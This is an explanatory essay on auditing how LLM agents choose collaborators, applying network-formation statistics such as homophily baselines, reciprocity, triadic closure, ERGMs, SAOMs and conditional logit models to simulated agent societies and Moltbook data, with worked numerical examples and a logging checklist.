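# Auditing how AI agents choose their partners with statistical models of network formation

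## What the audit measures and why counting ties is not enough

AI agents are programs that run on a large language model (LLM) and act on their own. They plan, call tools, exchange messages and hand parts of their work to other agents. When agents can choose whom to work with, follow or delegate to, their choices form a network. Social scientists and statisticians have long modeled how such networks form among people. An audit of partner choice applies those models to agents to find out what drives their choices.

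Suppose a company runs a coordinating agent that splits up large tasks and picks collaborators from a pool. The operator wants to know whether it favours agents that share its base model, meaning the underlying LLM regardless of any persona set by a prompt. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put eleven models from seven vendors in roughly this position. Each model worked through long tasks with a tool for passing a sub-task to a named peer. The study compared the share of delegations that went to the model's own vendor with the share expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 delegated to its own vendor's models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, Gemini-3.1-Pro did so 0.70 times as often, and Anthropic's models were neutral.

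The figure for GPT-5.5 rests on only 52 delegations, but even the same figure from thousands would be weak evidence that it favours peers from its own vendor. In the same data, Anthropic and Google peers drew a disproportionate share of the delegations from every other vendor's models. A Google model that often picks Google peers may therefore be doing what all the other models do, or it may be picking whichever peer is good at the job. The operator cannot distinguish these explanations from a preference for the model's own vendor by counting same-vendor ties alone.

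### Ties as data

A tie is a recorded link from a sender to a receiver, such as a delegation, a follow or a choice of partner. The usual way to store ties is a square matrix with one row for each sender and one column for each receiver, holding a 1 where the tie exists and a 0 where it does not. Here is an invented example with three agents on model A and two on model B:

| Sender ↓ / receiver → | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
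|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Five of the seven ties join agents on the same model. But look at the tie from A1 to A3. The two agents share a model; A3 is also the agent that everybody else has chosen; and A2, whom A1 already works with, works with A3 too. Any of these could be the reason for the tie, and so could a high rating on A3's public profile, which the matrix does not record at all. An audit has to divide the credit among five effects:

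- Homophily is a preference for partners similar to oneself, over and above what group sizes and other effects produce. Offered two equally rated and equally busy coding agents, an agent on model A delegates to the one on model A.
- Reciprocity is the tendency to choose those who have already chosen you. An agent sends its test-writing to the agent that sent it a bug to fix yesterday.
- The popularity effect is the tendency to choose agents because many others have already chosen them. An agent follows an account with forty followers and passes over an identical account with two.
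- The status effect is the tendency to choose agents because of a visible rank, reputation or label that is not itself a count of their ties. An agent hires the reviewer that carries a "top rated" badge.
- Triadic closure is the tendency to choose the partners of one's partners. An agent needs a translator and takes the one its usual collaborator works with.

There is some evidence that LLM agents respond to several of these cues. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested status against group membership in fifteen models and found that the stronger ones side with an individual's own record when it conflicts with what they have seen of the group. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) tested triadic closure by letting LLM agents add ties to a network that began as two equal clusters. Most models tended to link to agents with whom they shared neighbours. One measure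 was the probability that a new tie fell inside the sender's own cluster, and a value above one half counted as a sign of closure. If the two clusters had happened to run on different base models, an auditor could have read the same number as homophily.

The audit must also define "similar", because an agent can react only to similarities it can see or infer. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put nine to twenty-five agents from up to five model families into cooperative games where each agent voted and then messaged two peers of its choice. They scored how closely the clusters of agreeing agents matched the model families, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. In the two main games, the scores lay between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents saw no family labels, and between 0.24 and 0.76 when they saw true ones.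 When the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced the family names with colours, the clusters followed the displayed labels far more than the agents' real model families. With this split, success across the strictly cooperative tasks also fell from 96% to 81%.

That experiment manipulates the label directly, so it is strong evidence that the label matters. It is weaker evidence about partner choice, because the researchers built their networks from whether a receiver's next vote matched the vote the sender had reported. This measure mixes choosing a partner with being persuaded by one. The family label also does not always have much effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a majority from the model's own family raised conformity from 13.3% to 16.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

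### What random choice already produces

Take a pool of 60 agents, 45 on model A and 15 on model B, and let every agent pick partners blindly. There are 60 × 59 = 3,540 possible ties from one agent to another. Of these, 45 × 44 = 1,980 join two agents on A and 15 × 14 = 210 join two agents on B. Random choice therefore makes

(1,980 + 210) / 3,540 ≈ 62%

of ties same-model. An operator who finds that 62% of delegations stay within a model has found nothing.

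Sociologists call this 62% baseline homophily, and anything above it inbreeding homophily, or excess. Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, where they had GPT-4.1 models draw friendships among fifty fictional people. They divided the observed same-group share by the baseline share, so a score of 1 means no excess. A log with 70% same-model ties would score 0.70 / 0.62, or about 1.13.

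The pooled figure combines two groups with very different chance rates. An agent on A has 44 fellow A agents among its 59 candidates, so random choice gives it a same-model partner 75% of the time. An agent on B has only 14 fellow B agents among 59, or 24%. An A agent that picks its own model three times out of four therefore shows no preference for it, whereas a B agent that splits its choices evenly between the models picks its own at about twice the chance rate.

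Ratios from different pools are also hard to compare, because the baseline limits how high the ratio can go. With a baseline of 62%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.62, however strong the preference. In the benchmark of Gao and colleagues, a vendor with two models in the pool of eleven has a chance rate of one in ten, so the ratio could reach 10. Kilaru and colleagues had the same problem with shared interests, where a baseline of only 4.6% inflated the ratio.

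Correcting for group sizes does not remove other effects. Suppose that all 60 agents, whichever model they run on, are twice as likely to pick any given A agent as any given B agent, perhaps because A agents have a better reputation or already have more followers. No agent prefers partners that run on its own model, yet A agents now choose A 85% of the time, B agents choose B only 13% of the time and, if every agent makes the same number of choices, the overall same-model share rises from 62% to 67%. An auditor who compared that share with the random baseline would report mild homophily. Splitting the figures by the sender's model helps, because a general preference for A agents raises the same-model share among A agents and lowers it among B agents. The auditor still could not tell whether reputation or follower counts caused that preference.

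A better baseline can even reverse a finding. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a host agent chose one of six candidates that differed only in a short personality description, and was told that all six were equally capable. Hosts with a conscientious personality chose the conscientious candidate 28.9% of the time, which suggests homophily when compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. But hosts with no assigned personality chose that candidate 68.7% of the time on the same tasks, apparently because its description suited the work. Compared with this baseline, conscientious hosts were less likely to choose a candidate like themselves. Overall, hosts with a personality chose the matching candidate 11.1% of the time, which is below chance.

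This is about as clean as a test of partner choice gets, although every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and it tested similarity in personality, not in base model. It is clean partly because each trial was separate. No candidate had chosen the host before, and none had other partners the host could notice, so reciprocity, popularity and triadic closure could not affect the choice. All three can affect choices in a society of agents that deal with one another over days.

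### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a large pool is split evenly between models A and B, so that choosing partners without regard to model would give 50% same-model ties. The agents slightly prefer their own model, and 60% of their first ties are same-model. They then form more ties by returning those they have received and by linking to their partners' partners.

| How the tie arises | Same-model share if agents ignore the model at this step | Same-model share if agents apply the 60:40 preference again |
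|---|---|---|
| First choice | 50% | 60% |
| Returning a tie | 60% | 69% |
| Choosing a partner's partner | 52% | 62% |

If 60% of the ties an agent receives come from agents running its own model, and it returns ties without looking at the sender's model, then 60% of the ties it returns are also same-model, even though it has shown no preference. If it instead returns 60% of same-model ties and 40% of the others, the share rises to 69%, because same-model preference affects both the ties it receives and the ones it chooses to return.

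In triadic closure, an agent links to a partner's partner. With a 60:40 preference for its own model, 52% of these candidates share the agent's model, either because both steps stayed within the model (0.6 × 0.6) or because both crossed over (0.4 × 0.4). If the agent chooses among them with the same 60:40 preference, 62% of its choices share its model. This gain is small, but it grows with the preference, and at 70:30 the share rises from 70% to 76%.

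The closure row follows the model in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018). In this model, agents find candidates either at random or through existing partners, and accept similar ones more readily. Asikainen and colleagues fitted the model to human networks and estimated that amplification could account for up to about 60% of the observed homophily among political blogs, on the extreme assumption that every tie comes from triadic closure.

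Closure does not always increase segregation, though. In the table, closure without any preference yields 52%, which is above the 50% of blind choice but below the 60% already in the network. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. If agents already prefer their own group and every open triangle is equally likely to close, closing one makes a large network less segregated. With equal-sized groups, the network is still more segregated than it would be after adding a random tie. Whether closure raises or lowers segregation depends on whether agents apply their preference again when the triangle closes.

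Real data show both forces at work, at least among people. In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) followed the e-mail of 30,396 members of a university over 270 days. Very similar pairs were more likely than average to form new ties, but shared contacts and shared activities heavily limited whom people could choose from, and earlier choices had shaped those contacts. Kossinets and Watts concluded that a modest preference, compounded over many rounds, can produce striking homophily. We don't yet know whether LLM agents compound their preferences in the same way. In any case, the excess over the random baseline combines the agents' present preference with the effects of their earlier ties, and an audit needs to separate the two.

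### Why regression on pairs fails

An ordinary regression could predict whether a tie exists in each of the 3,540 ordered pairs from factors such as whether the two agents share a model and how highly the receiver is rated. But it would typically overstate the certainty of its results, because it assumes that the pairs are independent. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (Desmarais and Cranmer, 2017) points out that network data are far from independent. If one agent becomes popular, ties become more likely in all 59 pairs in which it is the receiver. If two agents trade favours, their two ties reflect a single relationship, but the regression counts them as separate evidence.

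The estimates can also be wrong. If a regression omits reciprocity and triadic closure, its coefficient for "same model" also picks up ties that those processes produced. Adding a column for whether the receiver has chosen the sender does not solve this in a single snapshot, because that column is the outcome of another row, so each tie is used to explain the other. A log that records the order of choices can avoid this problem, since earlier ties can then explain later ones. Shuffling the agents' positions many times and comparing the results with the real network gives a more reliable test of whether the label matters, but it does not show which kinds of dependence are present.

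Two families of model include the dependence in what they explain. An exponential random graph model (ERGM) treats the whole matrix as one outcome and estimates which features, such as returned ties, triangles or same-model ties, appear more often than the rest of the model would predict. A stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM) explains the change between successive snapshots of the network as a long series of small decisions. In each decision, one agent looks at the current network and adds a tie, drops one or changes nothing. Both models estimate the effects together, so the weight on "same model" should reflect only what the other effects leave unexplained, but only if the analyst has included the features that matter. Desmarais and Cranmer warn that ERGM estimates can be biased too if an important feature is missing.

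An operator deciding whether to release a system needs to distinguish the effects because their remedies differ. If agents react to a visible model label, hiding it may be enough, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend doing so. Hiding the label would do little if agents favor partners who are already popular or trust an outdated rating. Researchers developed ERGMs and SAOMs for ties among people and institutions. There seem to be few published fits of ERGMs to LLM agents and none of SAOMs. So the question is whether these models can distinguish the five effects in LLM agents' choices well enough to inform a decision about release.

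## Building the simulated society and recording its ties

An auditor can use ERGMs and SAOMs to analyse only the ties that the simulation records, so much of the result depends on how they set it up. They must decide what counts as a tie, which candidates each sender can choose from, what the sender sees of them and whether it can later drop a partner. They must also choose how many agents to run, for how long and how often.

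### What counts as a tie

Moltbook is a forum much like Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents, with humans as onlookers. Agents publish posts, comment on them and answer one another's comments. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, put reciprocity on the platform at about 1%. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, put it at 4.1%, and Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, at 19.7%. They counted different links over different periods:

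| Study | What makes a tie | Period (2026) | Data | Share of ties returned | Share of connected pairs that are mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Commenting directly on the receiver's post | 28 January to 8 February | 109,032 ties; at most 100 comments per post | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Commenting on the receiver's post or answering its comment | 28 January to 5 February | 148,273 ties from a public archive | 4.1% | 2.1% |
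| Holtz | Commenting on the receiver's post or answering its comment | 27 to 31 January | 70,145 ties; at most 1,000 comments per post | 19.7% | 10.9% |

The published figures are shares of ties. The last column uses the same counts to give shares of pairs of agents instead, and this change alone roughly halves every figure.

The rule for what counts as a tie also affects how many ties are mutual. Suppose agent A writes a post, B comments on it and A answers B. Zhang and colleagues and Holtz would record a tie in each direction. Price and colleagues would record only the tie from B to A, because they could get only direct comments on posts through Moltbook's interface. Under their rule, two agents have a mutual tie only if each writes a post and comments on the other's, and just 27% of the accounts in their data both posted and commented. The limit of 100 comments per post also removed ties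 to the most popular authors.

In Holtz's data, about 8,000 of the 115,031 comments answered another comment. If post authors wrote most of those answers, they could account for most of the 6,899 mutual pairs, and the rule used by Price and colleagues would have missed those pairs. The tie rule can't explain why Holtz's figure differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, because both studies counted the same kinds of link. Holtz covered the first few days, when about 6,000 agents were active, whereas the archive behind the 4.1% figure covers more than 27,000. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports 12.9% for data up to 4 February, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.3% over 40 days. Because the rule, the period and the data all vary at once, it is hard to say how much each contributes to the differences.

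Price and colleagues also offer a cleaner comparison, because they built two networks from a single crawl. In one, they tied each commenter to the author of the post. When an agent had ties to two others, those two were also tied to each other 2.6% of the time. In the other, they tied any two agents that had posted in the same community, and the figure was 99%, largely because one general-purpose community linked nearly everyone who posted in it. An auditor could therefore conclude that triangles are rare or almost universal, depending on how they defined a tie.

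Comparisons with people need the same care. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts mutual follows. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit. Most patterns of ties among three users, including reciprocal ones, were more common on Reddit. The exception was the pattern in which one user addresses two others and neither responds. So Moltbook is probably less reciprocal than a comparable human forum, even though no single figure for its reciprocity is reliable.

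A comment on Moltbook may not express a choice of partner. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents typically fetch a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and follow it, commenting on whatever the feed shows them. More than nine in ten post authors never comment in their own threads. Low reciprocity may therefore come from the checklist and the feed rather than from any disposition of the base models. For an audit of partner choice, it is safer to record a tie only when a sender picks a receiver from known alternatives, such as when it delegates a task or adds a collaborator. The auditor should set the rule for recording ties before looking at the data.

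### Who is in the candidate set

The candidate set is the group of agents that a sender could have chosen at a given moment. Public platforms rarely reveal it. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma, a score built from upvotes, was the best predictor of whether a post drew any response. But the feed ranks posts by score, so agents may respond more to high-karma authors because they prefer them or only because they see more of their posts.

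A simulation avoids this problem because the program decides whom each sender can choose, but the way it asks for the choice can change the network. Kilaru and colleagues asked for friendships among the same fifty fictional people in four ways:

- Sequential: the model took the role of one person at a time and chose friends from all 49 others.
- Local: the model again took one role at a time, but saw only 12 people drawn at random.
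- Global: the model saw everyone and wrote out the whole network in one answer.
- Iterative: the model started from the sequential network and revised it over three rounds.

Kilaru and colleagues produced 192 networks, varying the method, the cultural setting, the language of the prompt and the size of the GPT-4.1 model. On average, the global method produced about 140 friendship ties, or 5.6% of those possible, and the iterative method about 450, or 18.2%. Political affiliation usually produced the strongest homophily under the sequential, local and iterative methods, whereas age usually did under the global method. They suggest that age stands out when a model scans a long list, but they did not test this.

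The three sizes of model agreed on which attribute mattered most under each method, although the smallest differed from the others on about a fifth of possible ties. Religious homophily rose sharply when the prompt was in Hindi, while political homophily stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 times chance in all four languages. With only two runs per condition, these figures are rough. Still, an auditor who used a different method to ask each of two base models for ties could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models.

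The sequential and local methods suit an audit best, because each tie comes from one sender facing a known set of candidates. In the global method, a single model draws the network for everyone, so no agent chooses its own partners. Drawing candidates at random keeps the program from creating the effects that the audit is meant to measure. A program that recommends partners of partners, for instance, will produce triadic closure whatever the agents prefer.

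Small candidate sets, however, are more likely to contain agents from only one model. In the earlier pool of 60 agents, 45 run on model A and 15 on model B. If each sender sees six random candidates, an agent on B will find no other B agent in 18% of its sets, and its choices from those sets can't be used to tell whether it prefers its own model. With twelve candidates, the share falls to about 3%. The program could also guarantee at least one candidate from each model, as long as it records this.

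### What the sender sees

The personality experiment by Wang and colleagues is a good template for this part of the design. Hosts chose among six candidates described as equally capable. Five each had one strong trait from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions, and the sixth was balanced. The program shuffled the candidates' neutral names and their order in the list for every trial.

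In 150 of the 375 trials, the host had no assigned personality, and these trials served as the baseline. In the other 225, the host had one of the five strong traits, so one candidate always matched the host.

| Candidate's personality | Share of neutral hosts' choices | Share of choices by hosts with the same personality |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
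| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced | 0% | – |

Hosts with a personality chose the matching candidate in 25 of 225 trials. If they had chosen as the neutral hosts did, they would have picked a match about 45 times. This shortfall of about 20 is larger than the shortfall against chance, and conscientious hosts account for 18 of it. Extraverted and agreeable hosts never chose a matching candidate, but neutral hosts never chose extraverted or agreeable candidates either, so we can learn little about similarity from these results. The evidence that agents avoid similar partners therefore comes mostly from one of the five personalities.

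Neutral hosts' choices depended heavily on the task. They chose the open candidate in every creative task and the conscientious one in at least 90% of planning, problem-solving and synthesis tasks. In analytical tasks they split between the conscientious candidate (60%) and the neurotic one (37%), usually explaining that the neurotic candidate would be vigilant. Hosts apparently treated personality as a sign of ability even though the prompt said that ability was equal, so an auditor can't assume that such a statement removes the cue.

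Wang and colleagues used one description for each personality, so a particular phrase may have caused some of the agents' choices. They also used only one base model. An audit should use several wordings of each description and more than one base model.

It also can't copy the neutral baseline exactly when testing whether agents favour partners that share their base model, since every agent has a base model. The nearest equivalent is probably to give senders on different base models identical candidate sets and compare how often they choose each candidate. If the program also swaps the model labels between otherwise identical profiles, the auditor can separate the effect of the label from that of the rest of the profile.

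An audit can also use candidates of unequal quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, had models choose the best paper, product or job applicant after adding a misleading cue to a weaker option, such as a false endorsement or a claim of popularity. They kept the difference in quality small, so the best job applicant, for example, met three criteria and the others exactly two. The cues often misled models that were capable of identifying the best option.

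Tang and colleagues argue that a large gap in quality between candidates hides bias, and that having no gap makes choices random. The second claim does not always hold, because Wang and colleagues' hosts chose far from randomly among equal candidates. Equal candidates are a sensible default for detecting a preference. Adding some trials with a small, known gap would show whether the preference leaves the operator worse off.

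Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, tested whether letting agents see a group label makes a difference. Each simulation had 20 agents, split evenly between two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose an action, such as a compliment, cooperation or criticism. Lee used small open models from six families and ran each condition 20 times per model.

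Agents treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden, but all six models treated their own group better when the labels were visible. The effect was largest in Qwen3, which offered cooperation 15.8 percentage points more often to its own group and compliments 14.6 points more often. Even when the prompt mentioned only the groups of the agent and its current partner, between 34% and 80% of the bias in trust remained. This is good evidence that small models react to visible labels, but not that they choose partners by homophily, because the program assigned the partners.

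Lee's network also shows how a simulation can create ties that no agent chose. A tie existed when two agents' average trust in each other reached 0.6, and the program updated trust by fixed rules. If one agent complimented another, the program raised each one's trust in the other, so the receiver returned the trust without choosing to. The reciprocity an auditor measured in this network would therefore come partly from the program's rules.

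The threshold also made the bias harder to see. By Lee's criterion, a score above zero, only two of the six models produced a network that clustered by group, though all six scored higher with visible labels than with hidden ones. Zero is a slightly strict standard because no agent can have a tie with itself, so random ties among 20 evenly split agents score about −0.05.

### Whether ties can end

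A comment or a finished delegation is an event that can't be undone, while a follow or a standing partnership lasts until someone ends it. If an auditor adds up events, the network fills with ties that no longer mean much. On Moltbook, 93% of the agents with at least five actions had become inactive before the last two days of Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day period, but their old ties would still be in a cumulative network.

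One solution is to count only recent events, for instance by recording a tie only if the sender has delegated to the receiver within its last 20 tasks. The length of the window will affect the results. Price and colleagues found reciprocity of 0.95% over their whole period but only about 0.5% on a typical day, because the daily figure left out comments returned the next day.

For a SAOM, each agent should preferably keep a list of partners. The prompt should offer adding a partner, dropping one and changing nothing on equal terms. Wang and colleagues' hosts had to pick exactly one candidate, which shows whom they preferred but not whether they wanted a partner at all. Limiting the list's length makes choices more realistic, but agents may then drop partners only to make room for new ones.

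### How many agents, waves and runs

Studies of this kind do not seem to have an established sample size. A run is one complete simulation. Because agents within a run react to one another, the run is the closest thing to an independent observation, and sixty agents in one run do not count as sixty separate tests. Lee found 20 runs per condition enough for the main effect of visible labels but recommends at least 30 for weaker effects.

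In Lee's simulations, the bias in trust was still growing at turn 500, so its measured size depended on when the simulation stopped. The auditor should set the run length in advance and use the same length for every model.

An auditor could start with 20 runs of 60 agents, each making ten choices. That gives 12,000 choices, of which 3,000 come from the 15 agents in each run that use the less common model. Whether this is enough depends on how strong the preference is, which the auditor can test by planting preferences of known strength and checking how often the analysis recovers them.

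The number of waves, or snapshots of the network, is easier to choose. Researchers who survey people must choose their waves beforehand. A simulation can store every change in order, so the auditor can divide the record into waves afterwards and check whether spacing them differently changes the estimates.

### What to log

The log needs one record for every opportunity to choose, including those where the agent chose nobody. If it holds only the resulting ties, the auditor loses the candidates that the sender passed over. Each record should contain:

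- the run, the time and the sender;
- every candidate, in the order shown, with everything the sender could see about it;
- the state of the network at that moment;
- the choice, the stated reason and any failed or repeated attempts;
- the full prompt, the version of the base model and its sampling settings.

For every trial, Wang and colleagues stored the names, their order, the choice and the reason given, which let them check whether position in the list affected the choice. They found no sign that it did.

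The log should include the agents' instructions, because changes to them can change behaviour abruptly. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to reconstruct Moltbook's instructions from 41 archived copies and found six changes. New limits on posting took effect at once, while advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Without a record of the instructions, an auditor could mistake such a shift for a change in the agents' preferences.

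The receiver of each action matters as much as the action. When Lee made the labels visible to the LLaMA model, the frequency of each type of action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but compliments went to the agent's own group 11.9 points more often. A summary of action types alone would have missed this. Stated reasons are worth keeping, but they are not a reliable test either, because agents mentioned the groups in at most 31% of them even when the labels were visible.

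The log should also record any intervention by the program. In one of Lee's conditions, agents had a limited budget for cooperation, and the program replaced any attempt that exceeded it with a neutral action. Lee logged both the attempt and the replacement. The auditor should also note which agents share an operator, a prompt or a memory, because accounts under one owner do not choose partners independently. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and numbered names, in 13.7% of Moltbook's agents.

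### Checklist

Randomise:

- the candidates in each set, their names and their order in the list;
- visible cues such as model label, reputation and follower count, each independently of the others;
- the pairing of base models with personas, tools and tasks;
- the wording of profiles, using several versions of each;
- the order in which agents act, with a new random seed for every run.

Hold fixed across the conditions being compared:

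- the definition of a tie and any time window;
- the way of asking for a choice, including the language of the prompt and the options to drop a partner or choose nobody;
- the candidates' real ability, or a small and known difference in it;
- the mix of base models in the pool and the size of the candidate set;
- model versions, sampling settings, memory and platform instructions;
- the number of agents and the length of the run.

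## Modelling each recorded choice

Researchers who study friendship among people usually see only the resulting ties. A survey may record whom each pupil named in October and again in March, but not which ties formed first or whom else the pupil considered. A simulation's log records every decision and its candidate set, so an auditor can use a simpler analysis than an ERGM or a SAOM. The auditor can model each choice separately, estimating what made the sender pick that candidate from that list.

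The order in which ties form matters because different habits can produce similar networks. Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to grow a graph*, simulated networks in which half of the ties went to friends of friends and none depended on popularity. The finished networks still had a few heavily connected nodes, which researchers often take as a sign that popularity attracts ties. A model that included popularity but not friends of friends attributed 45% of the ties to popularity. Overgoor and colleagues knew the order of the ties, so they could also fit a model that included friends of friends, which explained the choices far better.

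### One choice, step by step

The conditional logit is a model of which option someone chooses from a known set. Economists use it to study how people choose a college or a way to get to work. Each candidate gets a score, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their coefficients. The probability that a sender chooses candidate j from the candidate set C is then

P(j) = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over every candidate k in C.

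Suppose that running on the sender's base model adds 0.8 to a candidate's score, and that having already chosen the sender adds 1.5. Four candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Same model as sender | Has chosen sender before | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | no | 0 | 1.00 | 5.7% |
| C2 | yes | no | 0.8 | 2.23 | 12.6% |
| C3 | no | yes | 1.5 | 4.48 | 25.3% |
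| C4 | yes | yes | 2.3 | 9.97 | 56.4% |

The exponentials add up to 17.68, so C4's probability is 9.97 / 17.68, or 56.4%.

In a real audit, the auditor knows the features and the choices but not the coefficients. Software estimates the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If the sender picked C4, the coefficients above give that choice a probability of 56.4%, whereas coefficients of zero would give it 25%. The software multiplies such probabilities over thousands of choices and looks for the coefficients that give the highest product. It normally finds a single best set of coefficients quickly, along with standard errors.

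A coefficient of 0.8 means that a candidate on the sender's model is exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times as likely to be picked as an otherwise identical candidate on another model. The marginal effect, the change in percentage points, depends on the rest of the list. If C4 ran on a different model, its probability would fall by 20 points, from 56.4% to 36.8%. The same change would lower C2's probability by only 6.5 points.

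The model also assumes that the ratio between two candidates' probabilities stays the same whoever else is on the list. This can fail when candidates are nearly identical. If the program added a copy of C4, the formula would give C4 and its copy a combined probability of 72%. But an agent that first chose that type of partner and then picked one of the two at random would still choose the type only 56% of the time. An auditor can test for this by adding duplicate profiles to some of the lists. If agents may choose nobody, that option needs its own row and its own constant in the score.

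### Earlier ties as features

Each of the five effects becomes a column in the data:

- Homophily: whether the candidate runs on the sender's model.
- Reciprocity: whether the candidate has already chosen the sender.
- Popularity: the logarithm of the number of agents that have chosen the candidate.
- Status: the badge or rating on the candidate's profile.
- Triadic closure: how many of the sender's partners have chosen the candidate.

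If the model uses the logarithm of each candidate's number of ties, a popularity coefficient of 1 means that a candidate with twice as many ties is twice as likely to be picked. Candidates with no ties need a separate column because zero has no logarithm.

The sender's traits cannot have columns of their own, because they are the same for every candidate on the list. They matter only in combination with the candidate's traits, as in "same model". A column for whether the candidate runs on model A is also useful. In the earlier example where every agent was twice as likely to pick any given A agent, this column would capture the general preference for A, and the coefficient for "same model" would be zero.

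The auditor must compute each feature as it stood at the moment of choice. Suppose an agent picks A3 on turn 10, when A3 has two partners, and A3 returns the tie on turn 11. By turn 500, A3 has forty partners. An auditor who took the features from the final network would attribute the choice to popularity that A3 did not yet have and to a tie that A3 had not yet returned. Features can also be wrong at the start of the record. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (Boschi and Wit, 2026) points out that reciprocity is zero for every pair when recording begins, which is wrong if the network is older than the record. A simulation should therefore start from an empty network or log its starting ties.

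The results can depend heavily on which features the auditor includes. Overgoor and colleagues modelled 20,000 decisions to follow someone on the photo-sharing site Flickr. With popularity and reciprocity in the model, the popularity coefficient was 1.149, so an account with twice as many followers as another was 2.2 times as likely to gain the next one. When they added whether the account was a friend of a friend, the coefficient fell to 0.715, or 1.6 times. Adding a feature can also raise the coefficient. In citations among climatology papers, it rose from 0.794 to 1.052 once they accounted for the age of the cited paper. They describe these estimates as descriptive, not causal. An auditor who randomises the visible cues can also estimate the causal effects of those cues.

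### Sampling the alternatives

In a pool of 60 agents, the auditor can keep all 59 candidates for every choice, but in a pool of 100,000 the data would become unmanageable. The usual solution is to keep the chosen candidate and a random sample of those the sender did not choose. Overgoor and colleagues sampled 24 unchosen candidates per choice in their Flickr data. This works because the conditional logit depends only on ratios between candidates, so leaving some out at random makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

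Uniform sampling is wasteful when the important candidates are rare. If a sender has 10 past partners in a pool of 3,000, a uniform sample of 20 will usually contain none of them and reveal little about reciprocity. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (2021) describes the same difficulty in studies of where people travel, since most destinations are irrelevant to any one person. It recommends sampling more heavily from the options a person is more likely to choose.

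The auditor then has to correct for the unequal sampling by subtracting the logarithm of each candidate's chance of being sampled from that candidate's score. If the sample includes all 10 partners and 20 of the 2,990 strangers, the partners need no correction, and each sampled stranger's score rises by 5.0 because each represents about 150 strangers. The correction also applies to the chosen candidate.

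Overgoor, Supaniratisai and Ugander (2020), in *Scaling choice models of relational social data*, tested both methods on simulated events among 5,000 nodes with a known reciprocity effect. Sampling alternatives separately from past contacts, contacts of those contacts and everyone else cut the squared error of the reciprocity estimate to roughly a tenth of that under uniform sampling. For a fixed amount of computation, they generally got better estimates by using more choices than by sampling more alternatives per choice.

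They also found that when simulated senders followed one rule for familiar nodes and another for strangers, a single conditional logit gave estimates that shifted with the number of sampled alternatives. An auditor should therefore refit the model with several sample sizes, because shifting estimates may mean that it combines different rules. In data from the payment app Venmo, a single model gave popularity a negative coefficient, but separate models gave a negative coefficient only among recipients close to the sender and a positive one among strangers.

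The choice set contains only the candidates that the agent could have chosen. If the program showed the agent six candidates, the set is those six. Adding others from the pool would make the agent seem to have rejected candidates it never saw.

### When timing matters

A conditional logit models an agent's choice of partner, given that the agent is about to choose. *Mixed Logit Models and Network Formation* (2020) separates this choice from the process that determines who acts and when. In a simulation where the program assigns turns, that process doesn't reflect the agents' preferences, so the auditor can ignore it. If agents decide for themselves when to delegate, their timing may be informative.

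A relational event model treats each interaction as an event with a sender, a receiver and a time. Every pair that could interact has a rate, which is a baseline multiplied by the exponential of a score like the one above. The higher the rate, the sooner the pair's next event is likely to be. Boschi and Wit illustrate this with invented data on academics visiting universities in other US states. Their reciprocity coefficient is 0.62, so each earlier visit in the opposite direction raises the rate by 86%. They estimate the coefficient by comparing each event with one randomly drawn pair that could have interacted at that moment but did not.

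Because these models compare pairs with different senders, an auditor using them can mistake activity for preference. In the pool of 45 A agents and 15 B agents, suppose A agents delegate twice as often as B agents, but all agents choose partners at random. Same-model pairs will have an average delegation rate about 27% higher than mixed pairs, because most of them have an A agent as sender. The auditor would need to add a term for how active each sender is.

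Dynamic network actor models avoid the problem by splitting each event into two steps. *Interactions, Actors, and Time* (Stadtfeld and Block, 2017) develops a version for events such as phone calls. The first step models how soon each actor becomes active, and the second uses a conditional logit to model which receiver it chooses. If the sender in the worked example delegates twice an hour, C4 should receive 2 × 0.564, or about 1.1, delegations an hour from it. An auditor who needs only the agents' preferences among partners can fit the second step alone.

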